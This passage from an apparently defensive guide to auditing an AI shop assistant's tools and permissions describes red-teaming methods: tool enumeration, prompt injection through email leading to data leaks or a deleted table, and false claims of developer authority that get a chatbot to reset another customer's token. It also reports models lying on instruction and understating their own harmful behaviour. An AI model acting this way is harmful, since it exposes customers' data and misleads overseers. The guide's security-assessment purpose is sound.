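A registry's own scanning offers limited protection. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a detector that flagged 620 skills across seven registries. Manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious, and 262 of those were in three registries that already claimed to check their skills. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the ClawHub registry, cautions that the presence of a malware scanner doesn't show that it works.

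The average rate is also a poor guide to the risk of a particular installation. A single attacker, who imitated well-known brands, published 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Searching a registry for a familiar company's name may therefore be riskier than picking a skill at random. If the shop wants a skill for its parcel carrier, it should follow a link from the carrier's website, then read the skill's instructions and scripts before installing it.

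## Listing what the model can reach

The rest of the map covers what someone could gain by influencing the model through its inputs, training data or dependencies. The tool manifest is the natural place to start, but a tool's description rarely includes the account the tool uses. In the shop's manifest, the description of get_order is only "looks up an order", but its database account can read the orders of all 40,000 customers.

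### From the tool to the network

The assessor takes each tool in turn and works down through the layers beneath it. For send_email, the answers might be:

| Layer | Question | Answer for send_email |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What does the code do? | Sends one message through the mail connector |
| Parameters | Which values can the model choose? | Recipient, subject and text |
| Credential | Which key or account does the code use? | A mailbox token that read_mailbox also uses |
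| Rights | What does the mail provider let that token do? | Read, send and delete mail |
| Network | What else can the machine connect to? | The orders database, the payment service and any internet address |
| Other agents | Which agents can it call? | None |

A single free-form parameter can make a tool very powerful. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of the official tool server from Snowflake, a data storage company. A tool on that server accepts any database query, so one line in the manifest covers everything the database account can do.

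The assessor should look up which operations each right allows, because its name is only a rough guide to its reach. In Microsoft 365, according to *Lost in Permissions* (2026), User.Read lets an application read the signed-in user's profile, while User.Read.All covers everyone in the organisation. But Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *MiniScope* that Outlook's Mail.Read is not a narrower version of Mail.ReadWrite, despite its name.

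The network matters because companies often leave internal services unprotected, assuming outsiders can't connect to them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool server for customer records that its owner had meant to keep internal. The server required no password, so anyone who could connect to it could query over 5,000 records. A tool that fetches any address the model supplies could reach such a service from inside the company. The shop has no tool like that, but a compromised library on the harness's machine could reach the same services.

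If the model can call other agents, the assessor has to list what each of them can reach too, because the model can act through them unless something limits the authority passed along. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that hands over a subtask also requests permissions for the helper. Those permissions must fall within a limit that the host program set for the whole task before the agent read any outside text.

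### Credentials in configuration files

An agent's configuration often contains the keys to everything it uses. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* lists these keys as a way for attackers to reach other systems without going through the agent. Dedicated programs for managing secrets are safer, but developers often put keys in ordinary files for convenience.

Some developers publish credentials in their code. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, examined the public code of 254 tool servers that connect models to databases. After excluding placeholders, they found what looked like working credentials in 46 of the servers (18.1%). These included 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings, which contain both a database's address and its login.

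The shop's mail connector can open the settings file that contains the payment key, so the map needs a line from the connector to the payment service, even though no mail tool's description mentions payments.

### Effective permission

A tool call's effective permission is the set of operations the call can perform. This set is R ∩ L, where R is the set of operations allowed by the credential behind the call, and L is the set that software outside the model lets through. An instruction in the system prompt doesn't shrink L, because the model may not follow it.

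The code behind get_order accepts one order number per call, but someone who steers the model can have it request one order after another. The effective permission is therefore still to read every customer's orders. If the harness took the customer's identity from their login and the code returned only that customer's orders, L would shrink to those orders and R would stay the same.

The map should record R as well, because L restricts only calls that go through the tool. None of the shop's tools deletes mail, so the model can't request a deletion. But a malicious update to the mail connector could use the token to delete messages, including those that would show what happened.

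The agent framework may not supply these limits. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the frameworks it audited could restrict which tools a model may use but did not by default check whether each call was authorised.

### Service accounts and delegated rights

A tool can act under a service account, which belongs to the software, or under rights that the current user has delegated. Delegation usually works through OAuth, a standard in which the user approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the outside service issues the software a token. The service can then restrict the software to actions that both the scopes and the user's own permissions allow.

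| | Shared service account | Current user's delegated rights |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the outside service sees | The assistant | The assistant, acting for a particular user |
| The most a steered model can reach | Everything the account can reach | What that user can reach, within the approved scopes |
| Expiry | Often none, if the credential is a fixed key | Often short, though the software may be able to renew it |
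| Revocation | Cuts off everyone at once | Can cut off one user |
| Tasks with no user present | Work | Need permission the user gave earlier |

The service account's biggest drawback is that it hides the user. Ma and colleagues explain that when several tool servers share a database login, the database can't distinguish a reporting program from a maintenance program and gives both the same rights. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, if a company gives all its staff the same token, the logs show every action under one identity, and a single compromised computer exposes the token for everyone. Replacing the token means updating every user's settings, which a large company may never do.

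Delegated rights limit the damage to one user's data, but an attacker who injects instructions through an email can still misuse everything that user has approved. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as email.send doesn't specify a recipient or a task. *OAuthHub* (2026) suggests that Google's scopes are too coarse for many applications, which have to fetch more data than they need and filter it afterwards. Delegation can even give broader access than a service account. The personal assistant that someone in marketing connected to the shop's mailbox may have all of that person's rights there, whereas a service account could be limited to reading one folder.

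In many systems, a user makes the request, but the tool runs under a service account because the outside system offers no other option. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a program that identifies the user, checks that they are allowed to use the service account, and only then attaches the account's credential. Without that check, anyone who can talk to the agent can use the account.

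A server can also apply one user's authorisation to another. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, describe tool servers that request authorisation once, store the result and reuse it for whoever calls next. An assessor can check for this with two test accounts, by authorising a call from the first and then making the same call from the second.

The shop's customers have no accounts on its database, so they can't delegate database rights in the OAuth sense. The nearest equivalent is for the harness to pass the logged-in customer's identity to the database, which then returns only that customer's rows. Many databases support this through row-level security. It works for the chat but not for incoming email, which doesn't come with a login. For email, the assistant needs a service account with very few rights, or it can ask the customer to log in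 before it opens an order.

### Expiry and revocation

A permission that was right when the owner granted it can later become excessive, which Surapani and colleagues call authorisation decay. A token may still be valid after its task has finished, and a call that was acceptable as the first step of a task may not be as the fiftieth. *CreepScope* (2026) similarly treats authorising each action correctly and keeping privileges minimal over time as separate properties, so a system can have one without the other.

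Permissions also build up. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tool servers, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features but keep them all when those features are withdrawn. The July 2026 revision of MCP's authorisation rules addresses part of this problem by letting a client start with a narrow scope and request more when a server rejects a call for lack of permission. Surapani and colleagues note that these rules cover only the connection between client and server, not what happens when one agent passes a task to another.

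The shop's mail token has no expiry date. Its entry on the map should record who can revoke it, how long that takes, and whether anyone has tried. A plan to revoke a key does not show that the key has stopped working. The October attack on LiteLLM used a key that the maintainers had marked for revocation in May.

### Seven requirements for authorisation

In their September 2026 review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for agents that use tools. They don't claim the list is complete, but it works well as a set of questions to ask about a deployment.

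| Requirement | What it asks for | The shop assistant today |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Attributability | A verified chain from each call back to a person | The database sees only the assistant's account |
| R2 Explicit delegation | Permitted operations, resources, recipients and time, in a form software can check | Nothing records whose order a lookup is for |
| R3 Narrowing at each step | No component passes on more authority than it received | The mail connector gets the full mailbox token |
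| R4 Aggregation bounds | Limits on what several permitted calls can reveal together | None |
| R5 Temporal validity | Authority that ends with the task and that someone can revoke | The mail token has no end date |
| R6 Runtime enforcement | An independent check that can stop a call before it runs | The harness checks only the format of parameters |
| R7 Tamper-resistant audit | Records that the agent can't alter and that lead back to a person | Logs are on the harness's machine, where the connector can edit them |

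Commercial platforms meet some of these requirements. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, an agent runs under a role that the platform verifies, so the owner can attribute every call to that role. However, the role doesn't identify the person who made the request.

Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanism against the seven requirements. They rated no family above "partial" for R4 and found no mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information to what its original task needs.

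For a small deployment with one agent, one organisation and a fixed set of tools, they consider R1 and R6 essential, R7 important for compliance, and the other four less urgent. This ranking doesn't quite suit the shop's small deployment, because strangers can write to it, it can both read private data and send email, and its mail token never expires. R4 and R5 therefore deserve early attention.

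### Granted, needed and the gap

The assessor can now compare each tool's access with what its job requires. Four of the six tools have a gap worth recording, all except the two that read help articles and public reviews.

| Tool | Granted to the credential | Effective permission | Needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_order | Read the orders of 40,000 customers | The same, one order per call | Read the current customer's orders | Everyone else's orders |
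| read_mailbox | Read, send and delete mail | Read any message | Read incoming messages | Other folders; sending and deleting |
| send_email | Read, send and delete mail | Send any text to any address | Reply to the customer | Other recipients; reading and deleting |
| issue_refund | Refund any order in full | The same | Refund up to £50 on the current customer's order | Larger refunds; other customers' orders |

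The "granted" column comes from account records, such as the database's list of grants and the mail provider's page of connected applications. The "effective" column comes from reading the code and trying a few calls with test customers. The "needed" column is harder to fill in because someone has to decide what the tool is for. The head of the orders team can do that better than the developer who set up the account.

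The gap in the mail tools should be easy to narrow. Gmail, for example, has 14 scopes, and a company can give separate tokens to the tool that reads mail and the tool that sends it. Narrower scopes won't close the gap in get_order, because the account needs permission to read orders but can read more customers' orders than it should. Closing that gap requires limiting which rows the tool can read, either in the database or in the tool's code.

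Sometimes a task has no single smallest grant of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this on the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. A grant counted as minimal if it was sufficient for a task and no other sufficient grant allowed only some of the same operations. Two or more different grants were minimal for about 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these figures don't show how often real agents face this choice.

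Two minimal grants let an agent read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One covers 286 operations across 10 services and includes the right to change BigQuery data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the owner worries more about damage or disclosure, so the map should record why a grant was chosen.

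Vendors' risk levels don't show how much a permission can reach. Microsoft assigns its highest level, 4, to two permissions that each allow listing and creating access grants, though one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11.

### Measurements of excess permissions

Several teams have recently measured excess permissions in agents and tool servers. They used different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable.

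*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a skill's action as excessive if the user's request didn't authorise it or if the task could succeed without it. For example, one skill was supposed to graph the user's working sessions from local records, but it also sent the report to an outside Telegram account.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 254 database tool servers | Compared the rights requested in setup instructions with the operations in the code | 81.5% requested more than the code used |
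| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 tool servers | Analysed code, with some live tests, for a check on each caller | 46.4% had missing, stored or reused authorisation |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote tool servers | Connected to each and recorded how it authenticates callers | 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used fixed keys and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Wu and colleagues | 68,312 skills | Generated tasks, then replayed them without the suspicious action | 9.6% took at least one excessive action |
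| Zhu and colleagues | 9 ChatGPT and Claude connectors | Compared requested scopes with the smallest set the tools needed | 6 requested too much |

The study by Ma and colleagues comes closest to the shop's situation. They sorted rights into reading, writing and administration, and counted a server's rights as excessive if its instructions requested a higher class than its code used. Of the 47 servers that explicitly requested full administrator rights, 31 contained only commands to read and add data. In a test, the researchers gave a reporting server an administrator's credential and fed its model hostile text. The server then deleted a table of users' names and email addresses, which the database allowed because of the credential.

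The 81.5% may be too high because it describes setup instructions, which a careful owner may not follow. Some servers also run queries that the model writes, and those queries don't appear in the code, so the servers may need more rights than the researchers could see. The figure may also be too low, because three classes are too coarse to catch much of the excess. The shop's get_order would pass this test, since it needs to read and its account can only read.

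The figure from Zhou and colleagues probably overstates the harm. They checked a random sample of the servers without authentication, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. The servers with OAuth weren't necessarily secure either, as all 119 they could fully test had at least one flaw.

Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested rights to 50 operations when its tools needed only 32. The connector offered only reading, but the extra rights included changing and deleting email. The shop's mail token has the same problem. The finding dates from December 2025, so both companies may have changed their connectors since.

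Excess permissions are common outside AI too. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. On average, applications had 285 times as many permissions as they needed, but a few with extremely broad rights inflated that figure. Excess permissions are more dangerous in an agent, because it chooses its actions while reading text from strangers.

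Models also tend to use excess permissions when they have them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario experiment in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

### Progent and MiniScope

Researchers have built programs that enforce least privilege, the principle that software should have only the rights its task needs. Progent and MiniScope are two of the best-known programs of this kind for agents.

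*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check between the agent and its tools. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. A solver, an ordinary program that evaluates logical rules, checks whether each change would allow any new calls. Progent automatically applies changes that allow none. Any other change needs approval, which the owner can leave to a person or set to automatic.

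Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another set. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so a reviewer's workload would be manageable.

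These results come from GPT-4o, an old model that was easy to attack. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 6.8% and fell to 0.5%. The model that updates the policy also reads tool results, so an attacker could try to get it to propose a harmful rule. Automatic approval would let that rule through. An owner can avoid this risk by writing fixed rules for the most important tools. For the shop, one rule could limit issue_refund to £50, and another could let send_email write only to the address on the customer's account.

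MiniScope takes the operations in the agent's plan and finds the set of OAuth scopes that covers them at the lowest total cost, where a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows. In symbols, it minimises Σ cost(v) · x(v), where x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if not, on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each operation. It then asks the user to approve any new scope, either once, for the session or permanently. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks every call before attaching them.

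Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the best commercial models found the smallest set of scopes only 70% to 83% of the time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. At the upper end, many people would probably start approving requests without reading them.

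Counting operations also gives each one equal weight, whether it reads data or changes it. In Xu's BigQuery example, minimising the count would select the grant with 286 operations, which is the one that can change data. Zhu and colleagues designed MiniScope so that an owner can substitute a different measure.

The two programs would close different gaps in the shop. MiniScope would show that the mail tools don't need the right to delete, but it can't stop misuse of an approved scope, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Progent can restrict the recipient, but anyone who stole the token could still use it to delete mail. Ma and colleagues built a third program, also called MAP, which blocks database commands above a ceiling set for each tool server. It would have prevented the table's deletion and added only 28 microseconds to the average query, though it reduced the median number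 of queries a server could handle by 13.6%. It doesn't limit which rows a server can read, so it wouldn't help with get_order.

### Harmless tools in combination

An assessor who reviews tools one at a time will miss some of what the model can do. The shop needs get_order to read an order and send_email to write to customers, and neither looks alarming alone. With both, the model can email a customer's address and purchases to a stranger. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) explains that a sequence of actions can amount to a breach even when each action complies with the rules, and that access controls that judge actions separately don't detect such breaches.

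The shop's six tools form 15 pairs, and longer lists soon have too many pairs to examine. It is quicker to mark every tool that brings in private data and every route by which data can leave. In the shop, get_order, read_mailbox and the assistant's memory bring in private data. Data can leave through send_email and through the chat reply, which is easy to forget because it isn't a tool. Every pairing of a source of private data with a route out goes on the map, to be ranked later.

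Limits on single calls can still break some of these pairings. If send_email can write only to the address on the customer's account, a stranger can no longer receive the data by email. If get_order returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the chat reply can't reveal anyone else's. A more general rule from Surapani and colleagues is to require fresh authorisation for any write that follows a read of untrusted content. In the shop, a member of staff or a logged-in customer would have to confirm a refund once the assistant has opened an email.

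Combining information from several tools can also reveal something that no single tool disclosed. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that works out people's relationships from their calendar, location, email and contacts. Restricting who can receive information doesn't prevent this if the person asking is an approved recipient.

Permissions can also combine across agents, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing these combinations when a company designs its systems. The shop assistant and marketing's personal assistant can't call each other, but both use the shop's mailbox. If the shop assistant sends a message to the shop's own address, the other assistant may read it and act on it with its own permissions. The assessor should therefore list every mailbox, folder and database that one agent can write to and another can read.

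## Asking the model to describe its tools

The assessor now has a list of the shop assistant's six tools and their permissions. Asking the model for its own list takes a minute. Comparing the two shows what an ordinary user can find out about the tools and where the model's list is wrong.

PortSwigger teaches testers to ask the model which APIs it can access, then ask for more detail about any that look interesting. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue records the same question as an attacker's technique, AML.T0084. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, reproduces the entry as *Discover AI Agent Configuration*. According to the entry, an attacker may open an agent's dashboard or configuration files, or simply ask "What tools do you have access to?" and use the answer to choose targets.

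ATLAS divides the technique by what the attacker learns. MITRE D3FEND's *Tool Definitions* covers the actions an agent can take, the external data stores it can read, such as SharePoint, and the ways it could send data out, such as email. D3FEND's *Embedded Knowledge* covers the agent's data sources, which may hold customer records, internal policies or credentials. An assessor should ask about data as well as tools, because the shop assistant's memory isn't a tool and a question about tools alone would probably miss it.

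### What the answer is good for

Asking a model to describe its tools gives the assessor quick leads when nobody can provide the source code. For example, if someone in a shop's marketing team has connected an AI personal assistant to the mailbox, asking the assistant what it can do may reveal that it can send email as well as read it.

The assessor then needs to confirm each lead with a harmless request. To check that the shop assistant can open orders, the assessor can place a test order with a made-up word in the delivery note and ask the assistant to read the note back. The made-up word is better evidence than an order status, because a model can guess that an order is "on its way".

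The model's answer also directly shows what any user can learn by asking, whether or not the answer is accurate. So an assessor who already has the manifest should still ask, once as an anonymous visitor and once as a logged-in customer, because the harness may give the model different tools in each case.

The model sometimes names a real tool that is missing from the manifest. The tool may run on the model provider's servers or come from a recently added tool server. The assessor should look for it in a logged request before deciding that the model made it up.

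### Invented tools

Models make up tools, at least when they have a task they can't otherwise do. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) took 296 tools from an existing benchmark and generated requests that only those tools could satisfy, such as a request for the current time in a particular village. They then withheld the right tool, giving the model no tools in one test and a single irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

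| Model | Version | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on a reasoning model's output | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

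The last column is closer to a real deployment, which nearly always has some tools, but it doesn't count inventions alone.

Being better at using tools does not stop a model from inventing them. When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason before calling tools, its score on a separate tool-calling test rose from 13.6 to 23.5, but its failure rate when no tool was available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. Training it on the same data without the reasoning step raised the failure rate only to 41.4%. Telling models in the prompt not to invent tools helped only slightly.

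These were small open models. Anthropic's commercial models have improved sharply on a similar test, though the results aren't directly comparable with those in the table. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 500 prompts that called for unavailable tools, such as a database or a program for running commands. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. Earlier models often wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result. CCStartup (2026) reports 89.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, though it mislabels this success rate as a hallucination rate. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs.

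Even at 89.5%, the model fails on about one prompt in ten. But all these tests put the model under pressure to complete a task, and a plain question about tools doesn't, so it may well invent fewer tools when asked to list them. The fake results make leads harder to confirm, because what looks to an assessor like a database record in the chat may be something the model wrote itself.

### Omitted tools and tools loaded on demand

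A model can leave out a tool that is in its context, perhaps because it is summarising or because it takes the question to be about what customers can ask for. The shop assistant might not mention read_mailbox to a customer, who has no use for it.

In other cases, the tool isn't in the context at all. A large deployment may have hundreds of tools, and sending every description with every request is expensive. *ToolRegistry* (2025), which describes a software library for managing tools, shows how a harness can avoid this:

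1. The developer marks a tool as deferred, and the library leaves it out of the descriptions it normally supplies to the model.
2. The library can produce a one-line summary of each deferred tool, which the developer may add to the system prompt.
3. The model also gets a search tool. It can look up a deferred tool by its exact name, or search names, descriptions, tags, parameter names and keywords.
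4. The search returns the full description, and the model can then use the tool.

If the developer skips the second step, a model that lists its tools at the start of a conversation can truthfully name the search tool and omit all the tools that a search would find. It may give a longer list later, after a customer's question has caused it to search. An assessor with access to the code should therefore read the whole registry, including the deferred tools. An assessor without access can ask the model again after making requests on several subjects, which may reveal more tools.

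### Instructions not to disclose

Many owners tell the model in the system prompt not to discuss its tools. The model may then refuse to answer, in which case the assessor at least knows that something is missing. It may also deny having a tool that it does have, and the assessor can't distinguish this from a true denial from the answer alone.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow a system prompt's instruction to state a falsehood, provided the falsehood seems to do little harm. A false statement such as "I can't issue refunds" could easily seem harmless. An assessor who can read the system prompt should check it for such instructions before interpreting any answer.

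The instruction doesn't keep the tools secret either. PortSwigger warns that attackers can usually get round limits set by a prompt, and suggests that testers who are refused ask again while claiming a role. This second request tests authorisation. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the next user.

### Facts the model never sees

Even a complete and accurate list of tools leaves out much of what an assessor needs, because the harness never gives the model that information. The model sees the tool manifest, also called the tool schema, but according to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Configuration*, an agent's configuration files also define its credentials for outside services and its behavioural settings.

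| Fact about get_order | Does the model see it? | Where the assessor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and parameters | Yes | Manifest |
| The database account can read 40,000 customers' orders | No | Database's list of grants |
| The code doesn't check whose order it is | No | Code |
| Customers write the delivery notes | Only if the description mentions it | Checkout code |

The model will usually answer questions about these facts anyway. If a customer asks the shop assistant whether it can see other people's orders, it may well say no, regardless of what the database account can access, because a well-behaved assistant ought to say that.

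The schema can also mislead an assessor who asks about parameters. ToolRegistry can add a parameter to every tool's schema where the model gives its reason for the call, and it removes the parameter before the tool runs. A model that mentions this parameter is describing its schema correctly, even though the parameter isn't in the tool's code.

Auth0, which sells login and access-control software, warns that developers can accidentally put a key or password in the model's context through a tool schema, with no error or log entry to alert anyone. Any user might then be able to get it from the model. The assessor should look for keys in the manifest and in a logged request, because the model may not mention a key in its context when asked.

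### What researchers have measured

There seems to be no published measurement of how completely and correctly models list their own tools. The closest studies measure something else.

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark of agents' "self-awareness", meaning their ability to tell whether a task needs tools or the model can do it unaided. For example, a question about the capital of France and today's weather there needs a tool only for the weather. Of the benchmark's 1,076 tasks, 310 need tools throughout, 398 need none and 368 are mixed.

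Li and colleagues first asked each of 18 models to name the tools a task needed, without running any. Then they let the model do the task freely and recorded the tools it called. They scored each set of tools X against the correct set T by their overlap, |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sets share no tools.

When tasks needed tools throughout, every model averaged at least 96% on naming them. When tasks needed no tools, the averages ranged from 8% for one version of Qwen3 to 94% for GPT-5. In 39% of the tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 correctly judged that it needed none but called one anyway. Adding irrelevant tools to the choices made models less likely to both judge and act correctly.

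The benchmark measures when agents use tools, not whether they list them correctly. A model could pick the weather tool every time it needs it and still leave it out of a list, so an owner can't use the 96% to estimate listing accuracy. If an owner asks a supplier about the model's tools, a high self-awareness score doesn't answer the question.

PortSwigger's second step, asking for details, tends to lead from questions about what a tool does to questions about when the model would use it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can answer the second kind. Across nine evaluations, they measured how often models gave in to a user's pushback, broke a company's policy or lied under pressure, among other behaviors. They then asked the models to predict their own rates. The tests covered 12 model configurations from six developers.

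When a model was given only a description of the situation, its predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.04 with its measured behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When it saw the questions but was asked about "capable AI agents in general", its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with its own behaviour. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. Larger, newer models were not detectably better at describing themselves in particular. Models also understated their own harmful behaviour, putting it about 15 percentage points lower than they did for AI agents in general.

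If the shop assistant says that it would never refund an order without checking who placed it, the assessor learns mainly what AI assistants are supposed to do. Requesting a refund on a test order would show what this one does. The same general knowledge may explain some invented tools, since a model might list parcel tracking because most shop assistants have it. This is only a guess, because Blandfort and Pawar tested behaviour, not tool lists.

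### Scoring an answer against the manifest

Without published figures, an owner can measure how accurately their own deployment lists its tools. Recall is the share of tools in the manifest that the model names, and precision is the share of named tools that are in the manifest. An assessor with only the chat window can't calculate recall, because they don't know how many tools there are.

Suppose a logged-in customer asks the shop assistant what tools it has, and it names five.

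| Tool | In the manifest? | In the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_help | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| read_reviews | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| get_order | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| send_email | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| read_mailbox | Yes | No | Omitted |
| issue_refund | Yes | No | Omitted |
| track_parcel | No | Yes | Invented |

The model names four of the six real tools, so recall is 4/6, or 67%. Four of the five tools it names are real, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. Li and colleagues' overlap measure would give 4/7, or 57%, but a single figure doesn't show whether the model tends to omit tools or invent them.

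The percentages also treat all tools alike. Here the model omitted the tool that brings in strangers' emails and the one that pays out money, so an assessor who relied on its answer would have missed the shop's most serious attack path. It is therefore worth reporting separately how many consequential actions the model named, here one of two.

A model may say "I can check on your order" without naming get_order. The assessor should count this as a match, but not "I can help with your order", which could refer to get_order, issue_refund or neither. The assessor should write down the matching rules before reading the answers, because it is tempting to be generous afterwards.

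Answers vary, so the assessor should ask the same question in perhaps ten new conversations. If issue_refund appears in only one of the ten answers, average recall stays low, but an outsider who keeps asking can still find out about the tool. The average shows how far to trust a single answer, and the combined list of correctly named tools shows what users can learn.

Each omission also needs checking against the logged request for that conversation. If read_mailbox was in the request, the model left it out of its answer. If it wasn't, the harness withheld it, and the model's answer was correct for the tools it received. Without this check, an owner might blame the model for the effects of deferred loading.

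The shop assistant described get_order as a tool that looks up an order, which matches the manifest and so counts as correct. But the description omits that the database account can read the orders of 40,000 customers. A model with 100% recall and precision would also omit this, because it isn't in the manifest.

### Whether disclosure is itself a flaw

Security teams disagree about what to do when a model readily lists its tools. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the threat model for an open-source AI agent, covers users asking the agent what tools it has. It rates the remaining risk as low because "tools are generally documented", while it rates the risk of someone extracting private data from a conversation as medium. It lists no specific protection against tool enumeration and recommends only that developers consider controlling which tools are visible. OpenClaw files tool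 enumeration under AML.T0040, which covers general access to a model, so a search by ATLAS number for the more specific technique, AML.T0084, would miss it.

OWASP takes disclosure more seriously. Its 2026 list has an entry for hidden context exposure, LLM08, which Invicti, a web security company, describes as a broader version of the 2025 entry on leaked system prompts. SecureFlag, which publishes security training, says exposure becomes relevant to security when the hidden text contains or reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions, trust boundaries or other details that materially increase what an attacker can do. It isn't clear from this wording whether a bare list of tools counts, or only one that gives an attacker a real advantage.

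Meiri (2026) argues in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, tool schemas and safeguards before they attack, so an owner who notices the probing early may be able to stop the attack. Meiri was writing for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI systems. Noticing the probing is also harder than it sounds, because "What can you do?" is a natural question for an honest customer to ask.

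The two positions differ less than they seem to. OpenClaw's tools are already public, so a user gains almost nothing by asking about them. The shop hasn't published its manifest, so a stranger who learns that the assistant can both read email and issue refunds saves some time and has more reason to try an attack. But the stranger could have guessed this from the shop's website, and hiding the tools' names wouldn't reduce what the tools can do, since a customer can ask for a refund without knowing that the tool is called issue_refund.

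Most owners can test a manifest by asking whether they could publish it tomorrow. If it contains a password, an internal address or the shop's threshold for fraud checks, that detail is the flaw, and the owner should move it out of the context. If the only objection is that people would learn what the assistant can do, OpenClaw's low rating seems about right, provided the tools have proper checks behind them.

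OpenClaw's suggestion about visibility is useful if it means withholding tools, not just keeping quiet about them. If the harness leaves issue_refund out of conversations with anonymous visitors and rejects any calls to it from those conversations, the visitors can't learn about the tool from the model's context or use it. An instruction not to mention refunds doesn't reliably prevent either, and it may lead the assistant to tell a customer with a broken mug that the shop can't give the money back.

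## Testing authorisation checks against false claims of authority

PortSwigger suggests that testers whom a model refuses should ask again and claim to be its developer. This is a false authority claim, an unverified statement in text that its author holds a role or permission they lack. If the model then complies, a sentence that anyone could type has changed what the tester can do. The assessor has to find out whether access to the tools depends on a verified record or on claims in the text.

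An authorisation check is the decision whether this party may have this action done to this resource. When a customer asks the shop assistant about an order, the record that should settle the matter is the customer's login. Four requests can show whether it does:

| | Text makes no claim | Text claims that the customer works for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Login owns the order | Lookup should run | Lookup should run |
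| Login belongs to another customer | Lookup should fail | Lookup should fail |

If access depends on the record, the two columns match. A lookup that fails without the claim but runs with it shows that access depends on the text. The test also needs the top row, because an assistant that refuses everybody would get the bottom row right. The shop's code behind get_order doesn't currently check whose order it is, so only the model could stop the lookups in the bottom row.

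### A check that consists of one sentence

Include Security's token-resetting chatbot has the same weakness, because only a sentence in the system prompt stops customers from resetting each other's tokens. The harness gives the model the logged-in customer's name. In the guide's invented conversation, a customer asks for another customer's token, and the model compares the two names and refuses. The customer then repeats the request but lies about who wants the reset. The harness still reports the same login, but the model now treats the request as the token owner's, resets the token and shows the new one to the wrong person.

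The design is at fault, because the account system behind the chatbot accepts any reset the model requests. The model didn't lack information, since the correct name was in the context both times.

The fix is to have ordinary code decide whether to allow a reset based on the customer's own login, which the model can't alter. Include Security would prefer to give the model no access to resets and have it explain to customers how to do their own. That would suit many shops, since customers often need only a link to the right page.

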